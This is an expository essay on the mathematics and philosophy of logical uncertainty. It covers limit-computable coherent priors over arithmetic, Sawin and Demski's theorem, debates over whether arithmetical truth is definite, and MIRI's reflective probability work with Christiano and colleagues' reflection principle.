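Hutter and colleagues therefore require positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model. Roughly, a model is separating if, whenever some object in it has a property the language can express, a term of the language names an object with that property. Nonstandard "proofs" of 0 = 1 have no names in the language of arithmetic, so the models that contain them are not separating. This restriction makes the two requirements compatible, and a prior can confirm every generalisation that has a separating model if and only if it meets both requirements.

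The construction of such a prior is short:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model, as χ1, χ2, χ3, and so on.
2. For each χi, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give the i-th chosen model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ... and add up to 1.
4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

Each χi gets at least the weight of its own model, and the Gaifman condition holds because all the models are separating.

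The first 99 models carry 99% of the weight, so checking whether φ is true in each of them is enough to find P(φ) to within 0.01. But no program can do this in general, or even decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues leave approximating their prior as an open problem.

For arithmetic, the problem has no solution, even if we only require computable guesses that converge to the prior. The axioms of Robinson arithmetic are true in the standard model, which is separating, so their conjunction A has positive probability. Conditioning on A gives a distribution that is coherent over Robinson arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition, so it assigns probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one. If computable guesses converged to the prior, then the guess for "φ and A" divided by the guess for A would converge to the truth value of φ, which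 Tarski's theorem rules out.

So a reasoner with this prior can learn from cases about ravens, but not from cases about numbers. Given the axioms of arithmetic, the reasoner assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability of either 0 or 1 before checking any even number.

### What guessing can achieve in the limit

Certainty about true Π1 sentences is easy to get if we require nothing else. To guess whether a program runs forever, we can answer "yes" until it halts and "no" from then on. This guess is right from the start if the program never halts, and otherwise from the step at which it halts. Every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that a search for a counterexample never halts, so this method converges to the truth on all of them and changes its guess about each at most once.

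The limit lemma, a standard result in computability theory, states that computable guesses can converge to the right answers to a family of yes-or-no questions exactly when some program with a halting oracle can compute those answers. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

*From guesses to the oracle.* Suppose computable guesses converge to the right answers. For s = 0, 1, 2, ..., we ask the oracle whether a program that searches for a change in the guess after stage s would ever halt. The guess changes only finitely often, so at some s the oracle answers "no", and the guess at that stage is right.

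*From the oracle to guesses.* Suppose a program with the oracle computes the answers. At stage n, we run it for n steps without the oracle. Whenever it queries the oracle about whether some program halts, we answer "yes" if that program halts within n steps and "no" otherwise. The real computation makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage on our answers to all of them are correct, and so is the result.

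No computable procedure that guesses "true" or "false" at each stage can converge to the truth on every Π2 sentence, such as "this program halts on every input". For any such procedure, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "the guess about D is 'false' at infinitely many stages". This statement is Π2 because it says that for every m there is a later stage n at which the guess is "false". If D is true, the guess is "false" infinitely often, so it never settles on "true". If D is false, the guess is "false" only finitely often, so it settles on "true".

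A reasoner that is certain of every true Π1 sentence could perhaps still treat Π2 sentences reasonably, by assigning moderate probabilities such as 1/2 to those it cannot settle.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that this does not work either. They wrote up the result in July 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI released the paper in 2014. The abstract in MIRI's announcement, *New report*, states that fulfilling the hope of approaching certainty about true Π1 sentences, together with "some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 sentences.

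**Theorem.** Let p_n be computable guesses that converge to P on every sentence, and suppose that

- P(σ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence σ
- if P(σ) = 1 and PA proves that σ and φ are not both true, then P(φ) = 0.

Then for every rational number ε > 0, there is a true Π2 sentence φ with P(φ) ≤ ε.

*Proof.* We can assume PA proves that every guess exists. If the program is slow, we let stage n report the last guess it finished within n steps (or 1/2 if it has finished none), which does not change the limits.

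The diagonal lemma gives a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to "p_n(φ) is below ε for infinitely many n". Like D above, φ has Π2 form.

Suppose φ is false. Then p_n(φ) is below ε only finitely often, so there is a particular number m such that the following sentence σ is true:

σ: for all n > m, p_n(φ) is at least ε.

The sentence σ is true, and a program can check each of its cases, so σ is Π1 and P(σ) = 1. PA proves that σ and φ are not both true, so P(φ) = 0. But because σ is true, the guesses p_n(φ) stay at or above ε after stage m, so their limit P(φ) is at least ε, which contradicts P(φ) = 0.

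So φ is true, and p_n(φ) is below ε infinitely often. Since the guesses converge, their limit P(φ) is at most ε. ∎

With ε = 0.01, φ is the sentence "the guess for this sentence is below 1% at infinitely many stages". It is true, but its limiting probability is at most 1%. Ignoring very long sentences would not avoid the problem, because writing φ takes only a description of the guessing program and the number ε. A reasoner with a short program therefore has short sentences of this kind.

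The only coherence the proof uses is the second condition, that a sentence gets probability 0 if a certainty rules it out. It does not require the guesses to be coherent at any finite stage, and it does not require P to give theorems probability 1, to add up over exclusive alternatives, or to satisfy P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1.

Some assignments meet the theorem's conditions, such as the P that gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and 0 to every other sentence. The "true until refuted" method produces computable guesses that converge to this P. The second condition holds because anything a true sentence rules out is false, and P gives every false sentence 0. But these beliefs are strange, because even when P gives probability 1 to "for all n, R(5,n)", it gives 0 to "there is an m such that for all n, R(m,n)", which follows immediately from the first sentence.

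### Full coherence makes certainty impossible

A sensible reasoner would also accept what follows from its certainties. Full coherence over PA requires this, since P(σ) must be at most P(φ) whenever PA proves that σ implies φ. But a fully coherent P cannot meet the other conditions of Sawin and Demski's theorem.

**Theorem.** If computable guesses p_n converge to a P that is coherent over PA, then some true Π1 sentence has probability at most 2/3.

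*Proof.* We again assume that PA proves that every guess exists. For each sentence, we keep a verdict that starts at "reject". At stage n the verdict becomes "accept" if p_n is above 2/3 and "reject" if p_n is below 1/3, and otherwise it stays as it was. Convergent guesses cannot keep moving between values below 1/3 and values above 2/3, so every verdict eventually stops changing. (With a single cut-off at 1/2, the verdict could keep changing forever if the guesses approached 1/2 from both sides.)

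Let δ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the verdict on δ is 'reject' at infinitely many stages", and let m be a stage after which the verdict on δ no longer changes.

- If the final verdict is "accept", let σ be "at every stage after m, the verdict on δ is 'accept'". This is a true Π1 sentence, and PA proves that it implies "not δ", so P(σ) is at most 1 − P(δ). The guesses for δ never fall below 1/3 after stage m, since the verdict would then change. So P(δ) is at least 1/3, and P(σ) is at most 2/3.
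- If the final verdict is "reject", let σ be "at every stage after m, the verdict on δ is 'reject'". This is also a true Π1 sentence, and PA proves that it implies δ, so P(σ) is at most P(δ). The guesses for δ never rise above 2/3 after stage m, so P(δ) is at most 2/3, and so is P(σ). ∎

The sentence σ states that the verdict on δ will not change again. The reasoner should be able to learn this kind of generalisation, since each new stage confirms another case of it. Yet the probability of σ never approaches 1.

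The bound of 2/3 can also be pushed as low as we like. If P(σ) is positive, conditioning on σ gives another coherent distribution that computable guesses approach, since we can divide the guesses for "φ and σ" by those for σ. The theorem then gives a second true Π1 sentence σ′ with conditional probability at most 2/3, so P(σ and σ′) is at most 4/9. The combination is again a true Π1 sentence. Twelve rounds give one with probability below 1%. (If some combination has probability 0 earlier, it is already low enough.)

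So full coherence forces arbitrarily low probabilities on some true Π1 sentences, instead of solving the problem with true Π2 sentences in Sawin and Demski's theorem.

The result also agrees with older work on theories whose theorems no program can list. A completion gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so a probability of at most 2/3 must be 0. Every completion of PA that a program can approach in the limit therefore rejects some true Π1 sentence, which means it contains a false claim that some program halts. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, attribute to Jeroslow in 1975 the more general result that a consistent theory containing PA does not contain all the true Π1 sentences if its set of theorems is limit-computable. For example, starting Feferman's guessing construction from PA plus Con(PA) ensures that the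 completion contains the true sentence Con(PA), but the completion is still wrong about whether some other program halts.

Jeroslow's theorem gives another proof that a coherent, limit-computable P cannot be certain of every true Π1 sentence. Mercier and colleagues use a procedure that turns a computable P into a completion of PA. With a halting oracle, the procedure also works for a limit-computable P, because the program can use the oracle to determine when its guesses are close enough to their limits. By the limit lemma, the resulting completion is limit-computable. If P assigned probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, the procedure would never add the negation of one, so the completion would contain them all, which contradicts Jeroslow's theorem.

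Allowing more limits moves the barrier to more complex sentences. With two nested limits, in which each guess is itself the limit of computable guesses, a coherent P can give every true Π1 sentence probability 1. One way to do this is to build a completion of PA plus all the true Π1 sentences. But Hájek's 1977 generalisation of Jeroslow's theorem, which Salehi and Seraji also report, implies that no completion obtained with two nested limits contains every true Π2 sentence.

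### What later approaches give up

No assignment can combine all three of the properties in the table below. Each approach has to give up at least one.

| Approach | Limit of computable guesses | Coherent | Probability 1 for every true Π1 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and colleagues' prior, given the axioms of arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes |
| "True until refuted" for Π1 sentences, 0 for all others | Yes | No | Yes |
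| Mercier and colleagues' mixtures of completions | Yes | Yes | No |
| The prior in *Inductive Coherence* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eisenstat's prior | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logical inductors | Yes | Yes | No |

In most later work on logical uncertainty, some true Π1 sentences never become certain. This is explicit in the prior of Garrabrant and colleagues, a variant of one that Demski published in 2012. It gives every sentence consistent with PA a probability of at least 1/2^k, where k is the length in bits of a program that prints only that sentence. "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, so it always has a positive probability, and the probability of Con(PA) never reaches 1. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat whose updates converge to a coherent distribution, and logical inductors also become coherent in the limit. The theorem therefore applies to both, and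 each gives some true Π1 sentences low probabilities in the limit.

Giving up this certainty seems to me the most reasonable choice for a reasoner that has to run on a computer. A program can't use the probabilities from Hutter and colleagues' prior, even in the limit. It can use those from the "true until refuted" method, but that method ignores simple consequences of the statements it treats as true. A coherent reasoner that is unsure of some true generalisations may still judge their individual cases well.

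Garrabrant and colleagues prove such a result for schemes they call inductively coherent. The guesses of these schemes respect certain logical relations between sentences that a program can list quickly, even before the scheme finds the proofs. If a program outputs a sequence of theorems φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., producing the n-th one in time polynomial in n, then the scheme's guess p_n(φ_n) tends to 1, even if the shortest proofs grow much faster than n.

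The sentences "n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1" form such a sequence. When n is large, the scheme gives the n-th sentence a probability near 1 by stage n. Its probability for Con(PA), the statement that no number codes such a proof, may still stay well below 1, because the scheme gives some probability to nonstandard models that contain a "proof" of 0 = 1.

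## 2012–2013: The dispute over whether arithmetical truth is definite

A reasoner's probability of 0.7 for Con(PA) is 0.3 too low only if Con(PA) is simply true. That requires "the ordinary numbers" to refer to one structure, or at least to structures in which the same sentences hold. Otherwise, a probability spread over several models of arithmetic may not express ignorance of any fact.

### Pinning down the numbers

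No set of first-order axioms, not even true arithmetic, rules out every model except the ordinary numbers, because of compactness. All models of true arithmetic agree on every sentence, which would be enough for assigning probabilities. But true arithmetic is defined by reference to the standard model, so using it to specify that model would be circular. A theory whose axioms a program can list avoids this circularity, but it leaves some sentences undecided, and these are true in some of its models and false in others.

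The usual way to rule out nonstandard models is to use second-order logic, which can quantify over collections of objects as well as objects. While PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula, second-order arithmetic has a single axiom that covers every collection P of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it: if 0 is in P, and s(x) is in P whenever x is, then every number is in P. A nonstandard model violates this axiom, because the collection of just 0, 1, 2 and so on contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but leaves out the model's extra elements.

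Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that these axioms are categorical, meaning that all their models have the same structure.

**Theorem.** Let M and N be structures in which 0 is not a successor, different elements have different successors, and second-order induction holds. Then there is a one-to-one correspondence between M and N that pairs 0 with 0 and successors with successors.

*Proof.* Let R be the smallest set of pairs (x, y), with x from M and y from N, that contains (0, 0) and contains (s(x), s(y)) whenever it contains (x, y). R is the intersection of all sets with these properties. We show by induction that R pairs every x in M with exactly one y in N.

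- The partner of 0 is 0. If 0 had another partner y, we could remove (0, y) and still have a set of the required kind, because 0 is not a successor in M. R would then not be the smallest.
- Suppose x has exactly one partner, y. Then s(y) is a partner of s(x). If s(x) had another partner z, we could remove (s(x), z), because the only pair that forces s(x) to have a partner is (x, y), and it forces only s(y).

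The same argument with M and N exchanged shows that every y in N has exactly one partner. ∎

Addition and multiplication follow recursive rules, so the correspondence preserves them too, and every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in M and N. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, built an account of mathematical meaning on this theorem. In *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), a dialogue with an imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers, he argues that we use axioms to specify which structure we are talking about. In his view, once the second-order axioms have done this, any meaningful statement about numbers is already true or false.

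But no program can list everything that follows from these axioms. Such a program would list the true sentences of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Second-order logic therefore has no complete proof system, and it also lacks compactness.

### The set theory behind the quantifiers

The economist Steven Landsburg replied within weeks in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), a post on his blog The Big Questions. One of his objections is that second-order logic is not really logic, because no computer can check second-order proofs. This is not quite right, since a computer can check proofs in the usual second-order systems, although no such system proves every consequence.

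Landsburg's other objection is stronger. Dedekind's theorem needs substantial set theory (the proof above considers all sets of pairs of a certain kind and takes the smallest), so Yudkowsky has explained numbers only by taking sets for granted. Landsburg sees no reason to find sets clearer than numbers, which people studied for millennia before anyone studied sets formally.

The objection matters because set theory also has different models. Its usual axioms, ZFC, are first-order, so by compactness, if ZFC is consistent, it has a model whose "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones. That model lacks the collection of just the ordinary numbers, so second-order induction holds for all the collections it does contain. ZFC proves Dedekind's theorem, so every model of ZFC has exactly one number structure, up to isomorphism, but different models can have different ones. Assuming ZFC is Σ1-sound,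 Con(ZFC) is true in some of them and false in others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic*, approaches to second-order semantics differ on whether "for every set of objects" has one fixed meaning or several possible meanings. Only the first reading makes the numbers unique. Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic* (2013) explains that on the second reading, second-order arithmetic is a first-order theory with two sorts of objects, and some of its models lack some of the sets. The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic set theory in sheep's clothing, and Turner's *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?* (2018) partly blames this remark for the logic's bad reputation among philosophers. According to Florio and Incurvati's *Metalogic and the Overgeneration Argument* (2019), a prominent objection to counting it as logic also rests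 on its alleged entanglement with mathematics.

So the theorem cannot persuade someone who doubts that the numbers are definite, because that person has at least as much reason to doubt that "all collections of numbers" is definite. It does no harm to someone already convinced on other grounds, such as Landsburg, who thinks that numbers are "just out there" and that we grasp them directly.

### An appeal to physical time

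In *Second-Order Logic*, also a dialogue, one speaker tries to do without set theory. If we build a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one, the speaker expects never to see it halt, because it halts only at nonstandard times and we experience only standard ones.

The other speaker answers that the same prediction follows from first-order set theory, which proves that PA is consistent. But we can then build a machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and predicting that it runs forever requires a stronger theory, for which the same problem arises. The first speaker concludes that people who make these predictions are secretly assuming that only standard times exist, whichever theory they cite. The second remains unconvinced and describes second-order logic as "how first-order set theory feels from the inside".

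The argument gives "this machine never halts" a meaning that does not depend on a choice of set theory, provided that physical time never ends. The dialogue raises the possibility that the universe will run out of usable energy. In that case, physics would determine only what the machine does within some finite number of steps.

### Same numbers, different truths

Many people who distrust set theory still trust arithmetic. Solomon Feferman wrote that the conception of the natural numbers is "completely clear, and thence all arithmetical statements are definite". Hamkins and Yang (2013), in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, dispute that the second claim follows from the first. They prove that every consistent extension of ZFC has two models, M1 and M2, with exactly the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication, and a sentence σ of arithmetic that is true of those numbers according to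 M1 and false according to M2.

The proof, in outline, is as follows.

1. Start with a countable model M1 of set theory that has nonstandard numbers. Numbers code sentences, so M1 also has nonstandard "sentences", which are longer than any sentence that anyone could write. M1 contains a set T of the sentences, including nonstandard ones, that count as true in it.
2. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines T in M1's number structure. From this, and from a richness property of such models called saturation, it follows that there are two sentences σ and τ whose codes have exactly the same arithmetical properties, although σ is in T and τ is not.
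3. Because the codes have the same properties, we can rearrange the numbers of M1 so that τ moves to σ while all sums and products stay correct.
4. Let M2 be a copy of M1 in which each number is replaced by the one it moves to. M2 has the same numbers as M1, with the same sums and products. But σ now plays the role that τ played in M1, so in M2 it is false.

The sentence σ must be nonstandard. Hamkins and Yang point out that the two models agree on every sentence of ordinary finite length, which follows by induction on length. The models also agree on every nonstandard sentence with an ordinary finite number of quantifier alternations, because for each such number a formula of arithmetic defines truth for sentences with that many alternations. The quantifiers in σ must therefore alternate a nonstandard number of times.

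So the theorem does not make the running time of any actual program indefinite. A program that halts at step 97 does so in both models. A program that really runs forever either halts at a nonstandard step in both M1 and M2 or halts in neither. If Con(ZFC), or any other arithmetical sentence that a person could write down, is true in one model and false in another, the two models must have different natural numbers.

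The theorem does show a gap in Feferman's inference, since two models of set theory can share a structure but differ on what is true in it. Closing the gap requires the further assumption that the numbers are the standard ones, so that every "sentence" is a real sentence. Hamkins and Yang reply that this begs the question, because models of set theory also differ on which number structures are standard. They consider another defence, by induction on the number n of quantifier alternations. According to this defence, truth is definite for n = 0, and if it is definite for n then it is definite for n + 1, so it is definite for every n. They question whether a notion as vague as "definite" can appear in an induction, but they welcome the attempt, since their main claim is that definite truth needs an extra argument of this kind.

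The logician Roman Kossak objected that σ changes its meaning between the two models, since it has the role in M2 that τ has in M1. Hamkins and Yang answer that σ is the same string of symbols in both models and refers to the same numbers. They also report an example by Jim Schmerl in which no rearrangement of the numbers turns one model's truths into the other's, so Kossak's explanation does not cover every case.

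### Ignorance, or all there is to know?

The philosopher Peter Koellner, whom Hamkins and Yang quote, describes a hierarchy of positions on how much of mathematics is definitely true or false. Three of these positions give different meanings to a probability distribution over models of PA. Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem, a Π2 statement, are good test cases because PA neither proves nor refutes them.

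Feferman, Landsburg and the set theorist Donald Martin hold that all arithmetical sentences are definite. Feferman also holds that the continuum hypothesis, a question about infinite sets, is inherently vague. If all arithmetical sentences are definite, only one completion of PA is right, and spreading probability over several completions expresses ignorance of which one it is.

For Con(PA), however, the ignorance is hard to justify. If PA were inconsistent, it would have no models, so there could be no distribution over them. A probability of 0.3 on models of "PA is inconsistent" therefore cannot represent the chance that someone will find a contradiction. All of that probability is on models that are certainly wrong about the ordinary numbers.

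Goodstein's theorem is different because it holds in some models of PA and fails in others, and this doesn't show which models are right. A probability of 1/2 can therefore express real ignorance about whether the theorem is true. Reuben Goodstein's 1944 proof, which uses infinite ordinals, removes that ignorance for anyone who accepts its methods.

**Only low-level sentences, such as halting claims, are definite.** One motivation for this view is that observation can verify a Σ1 sentence and falsify a Π1 sentence, but can support or undermine higher sentences only probabilistically. Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy* notes this difference but does not conclude that the higher sentences lack truth values. David Hilbert came closer to that conclusion in his 1925 lecture *On the Infinite*. He held that finite calculations and general rules that one can check case by case have real content,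 and he treated sentences with more complicated quantifiers as useful "ideal" additions. His position differs from this view because he did not think that the negation of a general rule had the same kind of content.

On this view Con(PA) is a fact, because it is the claim that a certain search never halts, so the verdict on a probability of 0.7 does not change. Goodstein's theorem is not a halting claim, and PA cannot prove it even with every true Π1 sentence added as an axiom. So even among the completions of PA that are right about every halting claim, some contain the theorem and others contain its negation. The view implies that the remaining spread between these completions is all there is to know about the theorem.

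It is awkward to treat halting claims as definite but Goodstein's theorem as indefinite. For each starting number, the claim that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0 is a true halting claim. Someone who accepts all of these claims can call the general theorem indefinite only by denying that "every starting number" has a definite range. That objection would also apply to Con(PA), which is a claim about every number.

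**Some hold that there are many equally good number structures.** Joel David Hamkins extends his "multiverse" view of set theory to arithmetic and considers the appeal to categoricity circular. Andrej Bauer, on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2023), calls the standard model "a mystical concept" and says that the Riemann hypothesis has a definite truth value "in each model".

For a pluralist of this kind, a probability distribution over models need not express ignorance. Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem each hold in some models of PA and fail in others. On this view, there is no further fact to learn, and no fact makes 0.7 a better probability than 0.2. The pluralist can still be ignorant of whether a sentence holds in all the structures, only some, or none.

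The answer also depends on which structures count. If they are the number structures of models of ZFC, Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem both get probability 1, because ZFC proves them. The indefinite cases are then sentences such as Con(ZFC) and the Π2 sentence "every program that ZFC proves to halt does halt". Even a pluralist who gives Con(PA) probability 0.7 should not bet that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed within a billion steps, or any other ordinary number of steps, because in every model of PA the search fails within that many steps.

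## 2013–2014: Probabilities that refer to themselves

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic, even if every sentence of arithmetic is definitely true or false. A new symbol True can hold of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, but adding it to the language also creates sentences that contain True. One of these is a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not True, so no consistent classical theory makes True(φ) equivalent to φ for every φ in the new language.

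In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed adding a symbol for probability instead. In the excerpt published as MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they discuss two standard responses to Tarski. One is a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate for the language below it. The other leaves some sentences, such as the liar, neither true nor false. They find the second unsatisfying because it also leaves many harmless self-referential sentences without truth values, and because the language has no predicate that tests whether a sentence has one.

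In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky describes where the idea came from. The aim was a program that could trust its successors' mathematics as much as its own, which Löb's theorem seems to prevent. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the four participants proved that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work.

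### The reflection principle

Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner actually gives φ, and let Pr(φ) be an expression in the language that is meant to stand for this probability. Statements about Pr have the form "a < Pr(φ) < b", where a and b are rational numbers. The base theory T consists of PA, induction for formulas that contain Pr, and axioms that make Pr(φ) behave like a number from 0 to 1. For example, if Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(φ) < b − 1/n for some n.

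Coherence over T does not by itself connect Pr to P. As the *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out, a coherent P can give φ probability 1 and yet give "Pr(φ) = 1" probability 0. The obvious remedy is to require that

a < P(φ) < b exactly when P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent P meets this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, then "Pr(G) < 1" would have probability 1, and so would G. So P(G) = 1, and by the equivalence "Pr(G) < 1" also has probability 1. But then the requirement, read from right to left, implies that P(G) is below 1, which is a contradiction.

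Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one direction.

**Reflection principle.** For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The numbers a and b can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A weak converse follows. If "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" has positive probability, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise, the principle would require P to assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) lying outside that interval.

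Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Its formal version is a sentence W that is equivalent to "Pr(W) < 0.3".

- If P(W) were above 0.3, "Pr(W) > 0.3" would have probability 1, so P(W) would be 0.
- If P(W) were below 0.3, "Pr(W) < 0.3" would have probability 1, so P(W) would be 1.

This leaves only P(W) = 0.3, and no contradiction follows. Under the principle, the reasoner gives probability 1 to "0.299 < Pr(W) < 0.301" and to every narrower interval around 0.3, but not to "Pr(W) = 0.3". It is certain that its probability for W is extremely close to 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to the value being slightly below 0.3, which is what W states, and 0.7 to the value being 0.3 or slightly above.

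The strict inequalities are essential. If the principle also held with ≤ in place of <, we could set both a and b to 0.3. "Pr(W) = 0.3" would then have probability 1, which would make W certainly false.

### Why such probabilities exist

The example covers only one sentence, but P has to satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, including sentences that refer to each other. The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, and W shows how it works.

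Suppose a reasoner initially gives probability x to W, the sentence "Pr(W) < 0.3", and then becomes certain that Pr(W) is within any given positive margin of x. If x is below 0.3, the new probability of W must be 1. If x is above 0.3, it must be 0. If x is exactly 0.3, Pr(W) could be on either side of 0.3, so any new probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph of allowed new probabilities against x stays at 1 until x = 0.3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the old and new probabilities are equal, at 0.3. If the reasoner knew x exactly, only the lowest point of the vertical part would remain, and the graph would jump from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

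**Theorem.** Some P that is coherent over T satisfies the reflection principle.

*Proof.* Let A be the set of distributions that are coherent over T. A is compact and convex (any mixture of two members is a member). For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all Q in A such that Q(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. We need a P that belongs to f(P).

1. The set f(P) is never empty. Take the ordinary numbers, and let Pr stand for the function P. Let Q give probability 1 to the sentences that are true in this structure and 0 to the others. Q is coherent over T, and every statement "a < Pr(φ) < b" that needs probability 1 is true in the structure.
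2. The set f(P) is convex, because if two distributions give a sentence probability 1, so does any mixture of them.
3. The graph of f is closed. Suppose that P1, P2, ... converge to P, that each Qi belongs to f(Pi), and that the Qi converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pi(φ) < b from some i onwards. From then on, Qi gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, and therefore so does Q. So Q belongs to f(P).

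An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that a map with these properties on a non-empty, convex, compact set has a point P that belongs to f(P). ∎

The third step would fail for ≤, because when P(φ) is exactly a, the nearby values Pi(φ) can all be slightly below a.

No program can compute P, since no computable distribution is coherent over PA, but computable guesses can converge to a suitable P. A program can list all the conditions on P, each of which involves only a few sentences. If the conditions jointly exclude some closed interval of values for P(φ), then by compactness finitely many of them already do, and a program can detect this by searching. A program with a halting oracle can therefore find which values remain possible and fix the probability of one sentence after another. By the limit lemma, computable guesses converge to the result. Like every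 coherent limit-computable distribution, this P gives some true Π1 sentences low probabilities.

### Infinitesimal gaps

In the example of W, completions with total probability 0.3 contain "Pr(W) < 0.3". Nearly all of these also contain "Pr(W) > 0.299", "Pr(W) > 0.2999" and so on. No real number is below 0.3 but above every smaller rational number, so these completions cannot describe the ordinary numbers with Pr standing for an actual assignment of probabilities. If we raise the threshold from 0.3 towards 1, the total probability of such completions rises with it.

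Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, showed that they get all of it. A completion of T is called a standard theory here if it consists of the sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers when Pr stands for some function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1.

**Theorem.** If P is coherent over T and satisfies the reflection principle, then P gives the set of standard theories probability 0.

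*Proof.* Let G be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1".

If P(G) were below 1, the principle would give "Pr(G) < 1" probability 1, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1.

For every n ≥ 1, P(G) lies between 1 − 1/n and 2. The principle therefore gives "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" probability 1.

Like every coherent distribution, P comes from a countably additive measure over completions. The intersection of countably many sets of probability 1 also has probability 1. So, with probability 1, a completion contains "Pr(G) < 1" and, for every ordinary n, "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n".

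No real number is below 1 and above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n, so no standard theory contains all these sentences. ∎

In models of these completions, 1 − Pr(G) is an infinitesimal, positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n, so its reciprocal is larger than every ordinary number. A reader of the first draft gave a similar argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement, using the sentence "Pr(G) = 0", and a coauthor agreed that the models must contain infinitesimals.

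The theorem also means that P violates the Gaifman condition as badly as possible. The sentence "there is an n with Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n" has probability 1, but each of its instances has probability 0. The sentence's probability therefore differs by 1 from the value the condition requires, compared with a difference of 0.3 when Con(PA) has probability 0.7.

P can still be correct about ordinary arithmetic, though. The existence proof still works if we add all of true arithmetic to T, because step 1 uses the ordinary numbers. The resulting P assigns probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence that does not mention Pr. Its completions include Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem, and only their statements about Pr fail to fit the ordinary numbers.

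The same reader showed that no single completion has positive probability. Take any sentence φ with P(φ) > 0, and let ψ be equivalent to "φ, and Pr(ψ) < p", where p is a rational number between one third and two thirds of P(φ). The argument for W gives P(ψ) = p, so ψ and its negation split the completions that contain φ into two parts, each with probability less than two thirds of P(φ). For any given completion, we can keep splitting the part that contains it. The probability of that part shrinks toward 0, so the completion has probability 0. A reflective P therefore cannot be a finite mixture of completions like those Mercier and colleagues use.

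### The finitely additive repair

Fallenstein's proof needs countable additivity to combine infinitely many certainties into one. Without it, we can put all the probability on standard theories.

Let T0 be the set of sentences that belong to every standard theory, and let P be reflective and coherent over T0. For each sentence φ, the set of standard theories that contain φ gets the weight P(φ). If φ and ψ belong to exactly the same standard theories, then T0 contains "φ if and only if ψ", so P(φ) = P(ψ) and the weight is well defined. Because P is coherent, the weights of two non-overlapping sets add up to the weight of their union. The weights also satisfy the reflection principle, since they are the values of P.

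These weights are not countably additive. We can sort the standard theories that contain G into countably many sets according to how far Pr(G) is below 1: by at least 1/2, by at least 1/3 but less than 1/2, by at least 1/4 but less than 1/3, and so on. Each set has weight 0, but together they have weight 1. This is like drawing a natural number at random when each number has probability 0.

The repair also makes P omniscient about arithmetic again. T0 contains all of true arithmetic, so P has to give every arithmetical truth probability 1. P cannot give a false arithmetical sentence positive probability, because no standard theory contains such a sentence.

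More importantly, the repair describes P as a distribution over standard theories but does not change P. A reasoner that used these probabilities would still hold a strange pair of beliefs. It would be certain that "Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n" holds for some n and also certain that it fails for each particular n.

### Does this define truth?

According to the *Walkthrough*, the paper ends by claiming that tolerating an infinitesimal error overcomes the liar's paradox, and that truth is undefinable, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. MIRI goes further in its announcement, saying the result seems to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning.

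Several readers of the draft were less convinced. One suspected that the theorem implicitly introduced a meta-language, because the paper did not show that the language can define P. This reader also noticed that the draft stated the theorem only for sentences without Pr, for which it was trivial. The authors answered that this was a slip in the statement and that the proof covers all sentences. The objection about definability is stronger, because the limit-computable P above is definable in arithmetic but gets some arithmetical truths badly wrong, and a P that gets them all right is not definable.

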